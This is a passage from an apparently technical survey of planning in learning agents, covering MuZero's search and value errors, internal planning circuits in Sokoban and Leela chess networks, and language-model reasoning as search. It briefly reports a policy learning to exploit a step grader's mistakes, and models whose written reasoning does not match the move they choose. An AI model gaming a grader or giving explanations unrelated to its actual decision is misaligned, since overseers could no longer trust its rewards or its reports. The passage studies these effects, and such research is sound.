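A value network learns mainly from situations the agent has reached. If the policy almost never takes an action, the network has been trained on few of the situations that follow, and its estimates there may be far too high or too low. Tree search with a policy prior seldom explores those actions. Breadth-first search explores them as much as the others and then picks the action with the highest estimated value, which favours actions the network has overrated.

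Sokoban has five actions. Suppose one is right, and each of the other four has a 10% chance of being overestimated enough to rank above it. With five simulations, breadth-first search evaluates each action once and picks the highest. If the errors are independent, it has a 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% chance of choosing wrongly, and only a 1.5% chance of getting through ten such positions without a mistake. MuZero's tree search would protect the agent here if the bad actions had low priors. With a prior of 1%, a bad action's score after 25 simulations is only 1.25 × 0.01 × √25 ≈ 0.06, so the search would probably never try it. A low prior can make the search miss a winning move, as an earlier example showed, but it can also keep the search from trying bad actions whose values are overestimated.

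The breadth-first planner differed from MuZero's in several ways. It ignored the prior, and it scored each action by the highest value found below it instead of averaging those values. Taking the highest of many uncertain estimates makes an overestimate more likely to determine which action is chosen. The experiment therefore shows that this combination fails with MuZero's value function, but a different planner without a prior might perform better.

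*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) also reports that the learned model's predictions become less accurate for policies unlike the one that collected the training data. Removing the policy prior generally hurt planning more with the learned model than with the true model. On two simple control tasks, however, search with the learned model improved on the policy alone when it used enough simulations.

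More experience does not always correct false values, because a good planner may never visit the states where they occur. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *TD-M(PC)²* with a small graph with two exits. From the left, a planner that looks one step ahead always finds the exit worth 10. It never visits the other exit, whose value the network overestimates, so the error remains. When the agent later starts from the right, the same error leads it to the worse exit. A policy that only followed the value estimates would have gone to the overrated exit early on and corrected the error.

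Lin and colleagues found large errors of this kind in TD-MPC2, the robot-control agent that plans three steps ahead. Its value function overestimated returns by 15% for a hopping robot with 4 action dimensions, 231% for a trotting dog with 36, and 2,159% for a running humanoid with 61. They added a training term that keeps the policy close to the planner's past actions, so that value training relies less on unfamiliar actions. This improved performance considerably, especially on the humanoid tasks.

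*Second Thoughts* (2026) adds a check when the agent acts. Its planner compares 256 candidate plans over four rounds. It then evaluates the winner and the policy's own proposal again, with four new random rollouts each, and can reject the winner. The winner of a large comparison has often been lucky in its first rollouts. New rollouts can reveal this, but not an error that the model makes every time. A rejected plan uses as much computation as an accepted one.

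### Unseen mazes

People often expect planning to help an agent in situations it was not trained for. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by training Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then placing them in new ones. Some came from the same random generator as the training mazes, and others had a different, hand-made layout.

With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, and beyond that scores fell sharply. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of agents trained on the test mazes and were also falling by 3,125 simulations. An accurate model can predict where Pacman and the ghosts will be, but the search still relies on the value network to evaluate those positions. If the network's estimates are wrong in unfamiliar mazes, searching further creates more chances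 for those errors to lead to a bad move.

Hamrick and colleagues conclude that search fails in a new setting if the policy and value function do not generalize to it, and that the agent may not need a model there if they do. In their own results, however, the agents that gained the most from searching with an accurate model were those trained on few mazes, whose networks generalized only partly.

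### Is search mainly a teacher?

The eight-task study suggests that search is useful mainly for improving the policy during training and is largely dispensable afterwards. Hamrick and colleagues note that they trained each agent on a single task, and that most of the tasks were deterministic and showed the agent nearly everything relevant. Except in the new mazes, they also tested the agents under the same conditions as in training. This setup favours a stored policy, which has had millions of steps to learn what a search would find in the same situations.

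A separate experiment on 46 Atari games gives search at the moment of acting a larger role. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained MuZero on fixed recordings of another agent's play. Search could not affect which data the agent saw, so any benefit in training came from better targets. They trained policies in three ways and tested each with three ways of choosing actions. These are the median normalized scores:

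| How the policy learned | Policy alone | Best value one step ahead | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the recorded actions | 54.0 | 159.2 | 169.7 |
| Imitating only actions that a value function rated well | 155.6 | 153.0 | 172.5 |
| Matching the results of search | 203.2 | 239.9 | 265.3 |

A policy trained on search results scored 203.2 without searching in the test, while a policy that had only imitated the recordings scored 169.7 even with search. This supports the view that search is more useful as a teacher during training. But searching in the test still raised the search-trained policy's score by 31%, and looking just one step ahead gave more than half of that gain. Search helped the policy that had learned least the most, more than tripling its score.

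Newer results from robot control depart further from Hamrick's pattern. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, tested trained TD-MPC2 agents with and without their planner:

| Group of tasks | TD-MPC2 with planner | Policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | 657 | 367 |
| HumanoidBench | 761 | 224 |
| Meta-World (success rate) | 0.67 | 0.38 |

TD-MPC2's policy alone achieves between 29% and 57% of the full agent's score. One likely reason for the drop is that TD-MPC2, unlike MuZero, does not train its policy to match the planner's choices. BMPC, a variant of TD-MPC2 that does, averaged 487 with the policy alone and 504 with the full agent on six control tasks from camera images. These tasks differ from those in the table, but the small gap is consistent with imitation transferring much of the planner's benefit to the policy.

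Even after a policy had learned to imitate a planner, planning at the moment of action still helped on some tasks, though it hurt on others. Spieler and Behnke replaced BMPC's planner with one that improves only five candidate plans by gradient ascent, using 15 model steps per decision. This raised the score on a reaching task from 2,117 for the policy alone to 4,348, but lowered the success rate on a button-pressing task from 100% to 67% across three training runs. Longer planning horizons and more rounds of improvement also reduced scores on some tasks. The researchers suspect that model errors are the cause, particularly when the planning horizon is longer than the one used to train the model.

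Board games provide a case where search is useful only during play. Ota and colleagues' KLENT method trains a policy without search. It learns a value for each action and shifts the policy towards better actions, with a penalty for large changes much like the one Grill and colleagues found in tree search. Across five games, its raw policy reached an average win rate of 50% after 75 million simulated moves, while the most efficient AlphaZero variant they tested needed 300 million to do the same. A good update rule can therefore replace search during training, at least on this budget. Ota and colleagues caution that AlphaZero might still perform better with far more computation.

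Adding a tree search after training nevertheless made KLENT stronger. In 9×9 Go, its win rate against a fixed opponent rose as the search increased to 800 simulations per move. A move with 800 simulations took 1.4 seconds, compared with 0.7 milliseconds for the policy alone. Go seems to require exact calculation at the moment of acting, whether or not the network was trained with search.

Extra search can also help with long routes. *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* (2025) combines tree search with a diffusion model that generates routes through mazes. In giant mazes, the method's success rate rose to nearly perfect as the search budget grew. An ordinary diffusion planner improved only modestly with more refinement steps or random samples, so the gain depended on how the planner used its extra time.

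A board game position stays the same while the agent thinks, but in many other settings the situation keeps changing. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) trains a separate policy to decide how long a tree search should run in real-time games. Hiding the timing information from this policy lowered its average score from 2,246 to 1,571 in Pac-Man and from 44 to 38 in Tetris, but did not affect its score in Snake. An agent that varies its search in this way can rely on its stored policy when time is short and search longer when the situation allows.

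## Do networks without an explicit planner look ahead internally?

A policy network chooses an action without running a search program, but it may still plan at decision time, as it computes that action. Training could give it learned responses to familiar kinds of situation, or a procedure that works out a plan each time it runs. The best evidence comes from networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban and from the policy networks of Leela Chess Zero. Both contain information about future moves that affects their current move. The Sokoban networks build and revise plans for a whole level. The chess networks look a few moves ahead in tactical positions, but they don't always play the move that this look-ahead supports.

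### What counts as planning inside a network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts because of them. Under this definition, the predictions don't have to come from a separate world model.

At the fork in the corridor, a network that has learned only the response "right" meets none of these conditions. A network that internally represents "right, then through B and C", and goes right because of that representation, meets the first and third. To meet the second, it must also represent something about where the route leads, such as the reward at the end or a wall in the way.

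*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes having a plan from searching for one. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A search generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes, and selects the best. A network could therefore have a plan without searching for it.

### Probing, patching and ablation

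Researchers test for internal plans by examining a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A probe is a small classifier that they train to read some fact from these numbers, such as the direction in which the agent will later push a box. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score

score(k) = wₖ · g

where g is a list of activations and wₖ is a list of learned weights. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. A probe might work out the answer by itself, so researchers compare it with probes trained on the raw input or on a network with random weights. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present. The network may not use it.

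Researchers can test whether a network looks ahead by intervening on its internals. In activation patching, they run the network on a position and on a slightly altered version of it, then repeat the first run with a few activations copied from the second. If the output changes a lot, those activations carried information that the network needed. In ablation, they set part of the network to zero and measure how much worse it performs. In steering, they add a vector to the activations to push the network towards a particular plan or preference.

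The chess studies measure such effects in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. A drop of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50% to 18%.

### A Sokoban agent without a world model

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on this game from rewards alone, with no world model and no search. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for every square. In the main version, three layers update this memory three times before each action, and the memory carries over to the next action.

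Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planning agent to cope with new layouts, learn from little data, and improve when it had more time. Their agent solved 99% of new levels after a billion training steps, while I2A, which simulates futures with a learned model, solved 84%. Their agent had trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When the researchers made it wait for up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

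An explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels. A larger version of the network solved 80% of them in less than 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small version solved 94% in 10 hours. The behavioural tests also don't show how the network solves a level, since a complicated set of heuristics might pass them too.

### Reading and changing the agent's plans

Bush and colleagues trained an agent of the same design and used probes to look for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can be "never". The smallest probes read only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, yet they far outperformed probes that read the board itself. Including the neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network stores the information square by square. Together,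 the decoded directions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

The routes take shape over several rounds of computation. In the examples that Bush and colleagues examined, several routes grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, which the researchers compare to a parallel bidirectional search. In some levels, the network first marks a short route that turns out to be blocked and then replaces it with a longer one. The researchers take this as evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but it rests on selected examples. The evidence that plans improve is more systematic. Across 1,000 episodes in which the agent had to wait for five steps, the decoded plans matched its later behaviour more closely as the wait went on.

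To test whether the plans cause the behaviour, the researchers built 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 where it could push one box along a short or a long route. They used the probes' own weight vectors to write "never" onto the short route and a direction onto the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way:

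| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vector | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vector | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, though their results varied widely. The trained vectors did much better in every case, so the agent acts on the plan that the probes detect.

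### What the agent does with extra time

Taufeeque and colleagues trained another copy of the agent and tested it on harder levels. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. Six extra "thinking steps", in which the agent sees the same board and doesn't move, raised its success rate by 4.7%, but the rate fell slightly with more than 16 steps. The extra time mainly prevented hasty mistakes. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, without them it put its first box on a target about four steps too early, which can block the way for the others.

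The agent also gained planning time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level, and the plan improved faster during them than at comparable moments (0.96 versus 0.60 points of probe accuracy per step). Six forced thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the agent with an option to stand still for a small penalty, it replaced many of the circling steps with waiting. Training on rewards had evidently taught the agent to delay until its plan was better.

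### How the network builds a plan

The follow-up paper *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced this process to the network's weights. The researchers found that many of the 96 numbers, or channels, stored for each square can be interpreted individually. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square. They counted 59 such path channels. When they erased these channels' memory of earlier steps, the success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%.

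Small grids of weights, called kernels, extend a path from one square to the next. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a straight corridor and the target is on square 5, so the agent has to push right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In simplified form, the process runs as follows:

1. The network detects the box and the target and activates "right" on square 1 and square 4.
2. A forward kernel extends the path from square 1 to square 2, and a backward kernel extends it from square 4 to square 3. The route is complete.
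3. If there is a wall on square 3, the network puts a negative value there instead. The backward kernel carries this value to square 2 and then to square 1, which erases the path and leaves room for another.

When two routes for the same box are active, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

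The kernels contain part of a world model, because they encode where a box ends up after a push in each direction. The path values also work somewhat like a value function, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them. But they don't encode route length, although the training reward penalized every step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers were able to use this to make the agent take the longer one.

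Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself optimizes for a goal. The circuit supports this in a modest sense, since it builds routes to targets and rejects blocked ones but has no general measure of how good an outcome is.

### Future moves in Leela's network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied an older 15-layer Leela policy network without its search program. Leela's developers built the network to play well, without interpretability in mind. The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. They count each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the starting player's second turn. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4.

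The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues patched these one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. The most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the squares of the first move and of the alteration, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. In the example, the network's choice of the knight move depends on information it stores at h4, where the rook will land two moves later.

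Information from the third move's square has to reach the square of the first move. Transformers pass information between squares through attention heads, which each assign a weight to every pair of squares. One head in layer 12 often links the third move's square to the first's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. Blocking what they pass on from the third move's square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

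Jenner and colleagues followed only the correct line of play and don't claim that the network compares different lines. They also chose difficult puzzles, and in most of them the opponent immediately captures the first piece moved, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes could barely detect the seventh, so it seems to be near the limit. In 609 positions with two about equally good first moves, patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. The later consequences of both lines seem to influence the choice.

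### Candidate moves in a newer Leela network

Lin and colleagues (April 2026) traced how Leela's newer BT4 network computes individual moves. They approximated each layer with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the features have a recognizable meaning, such as "squares that the opponent's rook defends". They then removed or moved features and measured how the move probabilities changed.

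Lin and colleagues used this method on the position from an earlier section in which the network gives an immediate checkmate a probability of only 28.8%. White's queen can mate by capturing a pawn on h7, where a bishop on d3 protects the queen and Black's rook can't recapture because a knight on g7 is in its way. The network represents these facts. When they cut the links that carry the bishop's influence from d3 to h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 23.4%. When they copied the rook-defence feature onto h7, as if the rook did protect that square, it fell to 9.3%.

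White's own pawn on g2 plays no part in the checkmate, but removing the feature that detects it raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%. The researchers attribute the lower original probability to features about defending White's queen and king, which favour a more cautious move when the pawn is there.

Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two leading moves. The overlap averaged 7%, or roughly 13 shared features. It fell below 2% in positions where the network clearly favoured one move. Features for the same move also affected one another much more than they affected features for the rival move. The network therefore seems to work on several candidate moves in parallel, whereas tree search examines them one after another. Low overlap alone doesn't show that the network looks several moves ahead for each candidate.

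### Correct solutions that the network overrides

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked whether the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found determines the network's move. They used the same network and read out a policy after every layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. They selected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", in which the network also gave more than 50% probability to every later move of the solution once the earlier ones were on the board, so it could play the rest of the solution.

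About 87% of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, and nearly half end in checkmate. In 68% of cases, the network instead chose a quiet move, meaning one without a check or capture. Yet in 97% of the puzzles, its own value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's square and cutting the link in layer 12 again had unusually large effects, though somewhat smaller than on solved puzzles, partly because the correct move started with a lower probability. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 63% of the puzzles, the look-ahead worked and the correct move ranked first until the last step of the final layer, which overrode it after the network had finished passing information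 between squares.

To find out what that computation favours, the researchers measured how each layer's policy weighs a property such as the safety of the player's king:

preference = Σₘ π(m) · Δc(m)

Here π(m) is the probability the layer gives move m, and Δc(m) is how much the move changes the property. Suppose a sacrifice lowers king safety by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 20. A layer that gives the sacrifice 70% has a preference of 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × 20 = −22. A later layer that gives the sacrifice 20% has a preference of +8. Across real positions, the late layers shifted towards protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

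Sandmann and colleagues next steered the network against this shift by adding a fixed vector to the activations in the next-to-last layer, which made the policy put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. They had calculated the vector from ordinary positions and chosen its strength on a separate general set of 10,000 puzzles. The steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the general set, its success rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 newly solved puzzles and 129 it no longer solved. Random vectors had much less effect.

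The steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set and solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. These percentages imply that about 240 of the 519 gains came from the second group, so the vector did more than uncover solutions that an earlier layer had ranked first. It made the network choose riskier moves, which helps in puzzles because they often require a sacrifice, but might not help in ordinary games. The experiment gives good evidence that a preference for safe moves causes many of the overrides, though the researchers haven't identified the circuit behind that preference.

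The network learned its policy by imitating a search, so that search might have favoured the safe moves. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training on the forgotten puzzles. It gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. More likely, the network learned a habit that suits most positions and applied it to these, where it doesn't fit. With enough search, the complete Leela program finds the forgotten solutions, but it needs more search than it would with the policy from the next-to-last layer.

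In these positions, the network meets two of the three conditions for planning. It represents a good continuation and rates it highly, but doesn't act on it. So finding a look-ahead circuit is not enough to predict what a network will do.

### Planning or specialized heuristics?

These networks may only combine many specialized rules, and the chess evidence doesn't rule this out. Cruz found that different attention heads matter for different patterns of captures, and that some respond mainly to checkmates and others to positions without one. He says he can't tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. But the same heads respond to a given pattern whether it occurs at moves one to three or three to five, so the network has at least learned rules it can apply at different depths. Because it has a fixed number of layers, it can't look further ahead when a position requires it.

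Plans that a system writes out can also mislead. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes language models that wrote explicit plans for a small board game, misdescribed the board, and still chose the best move. The paper therefore examines the models' internal computation, rather than their written plans, to judge whether they search.

The Sokoban network is harder to explain as a set of fixed responses, because it applies the same kernels to every square, round after round, and its plan improves with more rounds. It is less clear whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't compare complete plans by their value. They found no representation of a plan's value, and the levels on which the network needed more thinking steps weren't the ones that take a standard search algorithm longer. They later found in the weights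 a mechanism that makes routes compete. It selects among partial plans, but it does so by strength of activation, without estimating the total reward.

The 2024 agent also struggled with simple but long mazes. It solved zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 squares and failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it had. A textbook path search would have continued until it found the way. When the later study made the extension kernels 1.4 times as strong, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, so the procedure can produce longer plans. The original weights probably let the signal fade over long distances.

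The Sokoban network thus meets all three conditions, though its evaluation is crude. It does so using heuristics, such as a bias in its kernels toward going straight rather than turning. Leela's networks look ahead in some tactical positions, but nobody has shown that they carry out a general search.

### Could the same planning work in another domain?

The learned procedure is quite flexible within Sokoban. It handles new layouts, more boxes than in training, and, in examples from Bush and colleagues, walls that appear or disappear during a level. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output stage, which only accepts boards of the original size, and the modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both directions. The network receives the layout as part of its observation, so it can plan for a new one without retraining.

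The same weights encode the rules of the game and carry out the search. A kernel that extends a path to the right, for example, encodes the effect of a push and also builds and prunes the plan. If the rules changed so that the player could pull boxes, a programmer with a conventional planner would edit the model and leave the search alone, but this network has no separate model to edit. The features of the chess networks are just as specific to their game, with heads that follow the moves of knights, bishops and rooks.

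The network's design is more general than what it learns. Guez and colleagues trained the same architecture on several other tasks, including mazes with keys and locked boxes, and it did well on them. They trained separate weights for each task, however, and describe the result as an algorithm for approximate planning that is "tailored to the domain". Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in an agent trained separately on Mini Pacman, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

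These results are evidence against a general planner with a replaceable model, since training produced planning in which prediction and choice share the same parts of the network. But each network learned a single game with fixed rules, so it gained nothing from separating prediction from choice. A network that had to play many games, or one game under changing rules, would benefit more from separating them. Cruz suggests testing chess networks on slightly modified rules, which would show how much their look-ahead depends on the original rules.

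## Is a language model's reasoning before it answers a form of search?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the network processes the text so far in one pass and outputs probabilities for the next token. This makes the model a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, often in thousands of tokens. Each of these tokens adds another pass, and later passes can use the text that earlier ones produced. At the fork in the corridor, such a model might write that going left is worth 3.6 and going right is worth 8.1, so it should go right.

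A language model's reasoning before it answers is decision-time planning in Alver and Precup's sense, since it produces one answer to the current problem. But the trained network can both choose which option to examine and predict what follows, without a separate planner or simulator, so the planning procedure is itself amortized. MuZero's program fixes how its search picks branches and how many simulations it runs, whereas training determines when a reasoning model checks a step, gives up on an approach or stops.

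A language model's written reasoning can be a search in the sense used for the Sokoban networks, comparing several plans by their predicted outcomes, but it doesn't have to be. Developers can guarantee a search by running it in an outside program that uses the model to generate moves and evaluations. They can also train the model to write out a search in a fixed format, or reward only correct answers without specifying the form of the reasoning.

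### Search around the model and search in its text

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) tested both search run outside the model and search the model writes out itself. They trained MAV, a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters, on board games in text form. MAV lists the legal moves in a position and estimates the chance of winning after each. It can also write out the position that results from a given move, so one network acts as world model, value function and policy. On randomly generated chess boards, unlike any in normal play, it still produced the correct next position 99.6% of the time.

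For the outside search, an MCTS program calls MAV at every new node and needs no rules of chess of its own:

| Player | Estimated chess Elo |
|---|---|
| MAV alone | 2923 |
| MAV with 100 simulations | 2988 |
| MAV with 500 simulations | 3131 |
| MAV with 2,000 simulations | 3209 |
| Stockfish, strongest setting | 3474 |

Schultz and colleagues warn that these estimates are inaccurate for the searching versions, because the scale comes from fast games that those versions would be too slow to play. In the tournament's own ratings, 2,000 simulations added 340 points, which gives an expected score of 88% against MAV alone.

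The researchers trained MAV further on search trees written as text so that it could write out its own search. The model writes down a few good moves, the positions they lead to and the values of those positions. It then carries the values back to the start, assuming each player picks the move that is best for them. The prompt sets the depth of the tree and the number of moves to consider in each position. The model produced a tree of the right shape in 99.6% of positions, and its strength rose with the number of tokens. In one example, it first rated a move to d6 highest, then examined its three best moves one step further and switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

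The outside search had a far larger budget. The largest written-out search in the tests considered four moves per position to a depth of two, or at most 4 + 16 = 20 positions beyond the current one. Trees with five moves per position and a depth of three, or up to 155 positions, were too long, so the researchers left them out of the training data. The test games also differed, since those with written-out search stopped once one side had a decisive advantage. The results therefore show that both methods help, but not which is better for the same amount of computation.

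### Reasoning shaped by rewards alone

The Chinese company DeepSeek left the form of the reasoning open. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how its researchers trained a model called R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers. For each problem, the model writes 16 solutions. Each earns a reward for a correct final answer and for keeping to the required format, and the training program then calculates

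advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If all 16 solutions have the right format and 4 are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in a solution gets that solution's advantage, so training makes a correct solution more likely as a whole, including any false start and the correction that followed it. As training went on, R1-Zero wrote longer solutions, checked its work more and tried more alternatives. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

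DeepSeek's researchers had also tried to copy AlphaZero's loop. They had the model divide its solutions into marked steps and ran MCTS over the steps, guided by a value model. They then trained the policy and the value model on the solutions the search found, and repeated the process. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons why this didn't scale.

The first difficulty is the number of possible continuations. A game with 30 legal moves per turn has 900 possible sequences of two moves, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion sequences of two tokens. The researchers limited how far the search could extend each node, but then it could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The second difficulty is the value model, which guides every step of the search. Learning to judge a half-finished argument is hard, and without good judgments the training loop did not keep improving the policy. The researchers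 had a similar problem when they used a model to grade individual steps, because the policy learned to exploit the grader's mistakes.

They add that MCTS can still help at answer time if a good value model already exists, and that their failure doesn't prove the approach unworkable. Later that year, *DeepSearch* (2025) built tree search into the reinforcement learning of a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, so that it explored more solutions during training. The model averaged 62.95% on mathematical benchmarks, a record for its size at the time, and training took less than a fifth of the computing time. Search can therefore help train language models, as it does MuZero.

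R1, the finished version of DeepSeek's model, is still less thorough than a systematic search and sometimes follows a wrong line of reasoning to the end. It solved 79.8% of the AIME problems in a single attempt, and at least one of 64 attempts was correct for 90.0% of them. Taking the most common answer from several attempts gave 86.7%, so a simple procedure outside the model still improved on its own reasoning.

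### How much do results depend on reasoning at answer time?

R1 shares its base network with DeepSeek-V3, a model without long reasoning:

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5% | 90.8% |

The gain is large on problems that take many steps but small on those that mostly require recalling a fact. The two models had different training after the base stage, so part of the gain may come from better-trained weights. A cleaner test would make R1 answer without reasoning first, much as Hamrick and colleagues switched off MuZero's search.

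R1 also adjusts the length of its reasoning. On a set of competition problems from 2024, it used an average of 8,793 tokens, with fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It solved 61.8% of the problems, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without such reasoning, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Giving GPT-4o more computation by taking the most common answer from 64 separate attempts raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Separate attempts can't use one another's results, whereas later steps in long reasoning can build on what earlier ones found, as they can in tree search.

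The benefit extends beyond mathematics and programming. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) compared nine leading models, some of them specially trained for long reasoning. Working step by step could help on every task it studied, including calendar planning and navigation.

### Does the written reasoning determine the move?

If the reasoning is planning, the final action should depend on it. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, found that in chess this dependence can vary with the training data. They first trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter language model to name the best move immediately, and another to write out the best line of play (four to six moves, counting both sides) and its effect on the evaluation. They then trained both versions to reason before answering, rewarding good answers.

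| First-stage data | Legal moves | Average rank of move (1 = best) | Reasoning quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best moves | 98% | 0.82 | 2.2 |
| Best lines | 93% | 0.75 | 5.1 |
| Best moves, then best lines | 98% | 0.83 | 4.8 |

The model trained on single moves played well, but its reasoning often had no connection to its move. In one case it discussed moving the king to f2 and making the rooks more active, then answered with b2 to b3, which it had never mentioned. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that this model had learned to find good moves internally but was poor at putting chess into words. Rewarding the final move then improved the moves but not the text. The reasoning of the models trained on lines of play was mostly consistent with their moves.

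Another language model judged this consistency, and its scores agreed only moderately with the researchers' own. Consistency also doesn't prove that the text caused the move, because a model could choose a move internally and then write a justification to match.

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested the effect of the text more directly by having Qwen2.5-32B rank every legal move in 50 endgame puzzles, with and without an explanation taken from a different puzzle. A brief explanation of this kind cut the share of puzzles with the correct move in the top three from 42% to 26%, so written text can change the model's choice of move even when it has nothing to do with the position.

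GPT-4.1-mini's explanations contained little information about the move beyond naming it. Parfenova asked a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, to guess which move an explanation supported. It succeeded 68% of the time with the full text, 7.3% with the moves masked, and 4.7% with no explanation. GPT-4.1-mini found the correct move in fewer than one puzzle in ten, so a stronger reasoning model might do better.

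Text in the form of a search isn't enough either. Dionisopoulos and colleagues also trained a model on prose that described a search, with candidate moves, replies and rejected branches. After the reward stage, its moves had an average rank of 0.53, against 0.71 for a model trained on the same number of tokens of best moves. Most of the prose was stock phrases, which a model can learn to predict without understanding the position. MAV's search format was much more compact, and MAV played strong chess before it learned to search.

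### Training a model to need less reasoning

Developers can train language models on the results of reasoning, much as AlphaZero trains its policy on the results of search. How much computation this saves depends on whether the model learns to reproduce the reasoning or only the answer. DeepSeek trained smaller models on 800,000 samples produced with R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size that learned through its own trial and error scored 47.0%. The smaller models had learned R1's way of reasoning, so they still wrote long solutions.

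*Sandwich Reasoning* (2026) instead trains the immediate answer, in a system that corrects search queries. The model writes a correction, then its reasoning, then a final correction, and training rewards it when the two corrections agree. The model learns to start with the answer it would have reached by reasoning, so a user can have that answer without waiting. Both corrections can still contain the same mistake.

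*System-1.5 Reasoning* (2025) trains a model to carry out reasoning steps at answer time in its internal activations instead of in text, and to use less computation on easy ones. The model wrote 91% fewer tokens and ran more than 20 times as fast, with accuracy comparable to that of models trained to write out their steps.

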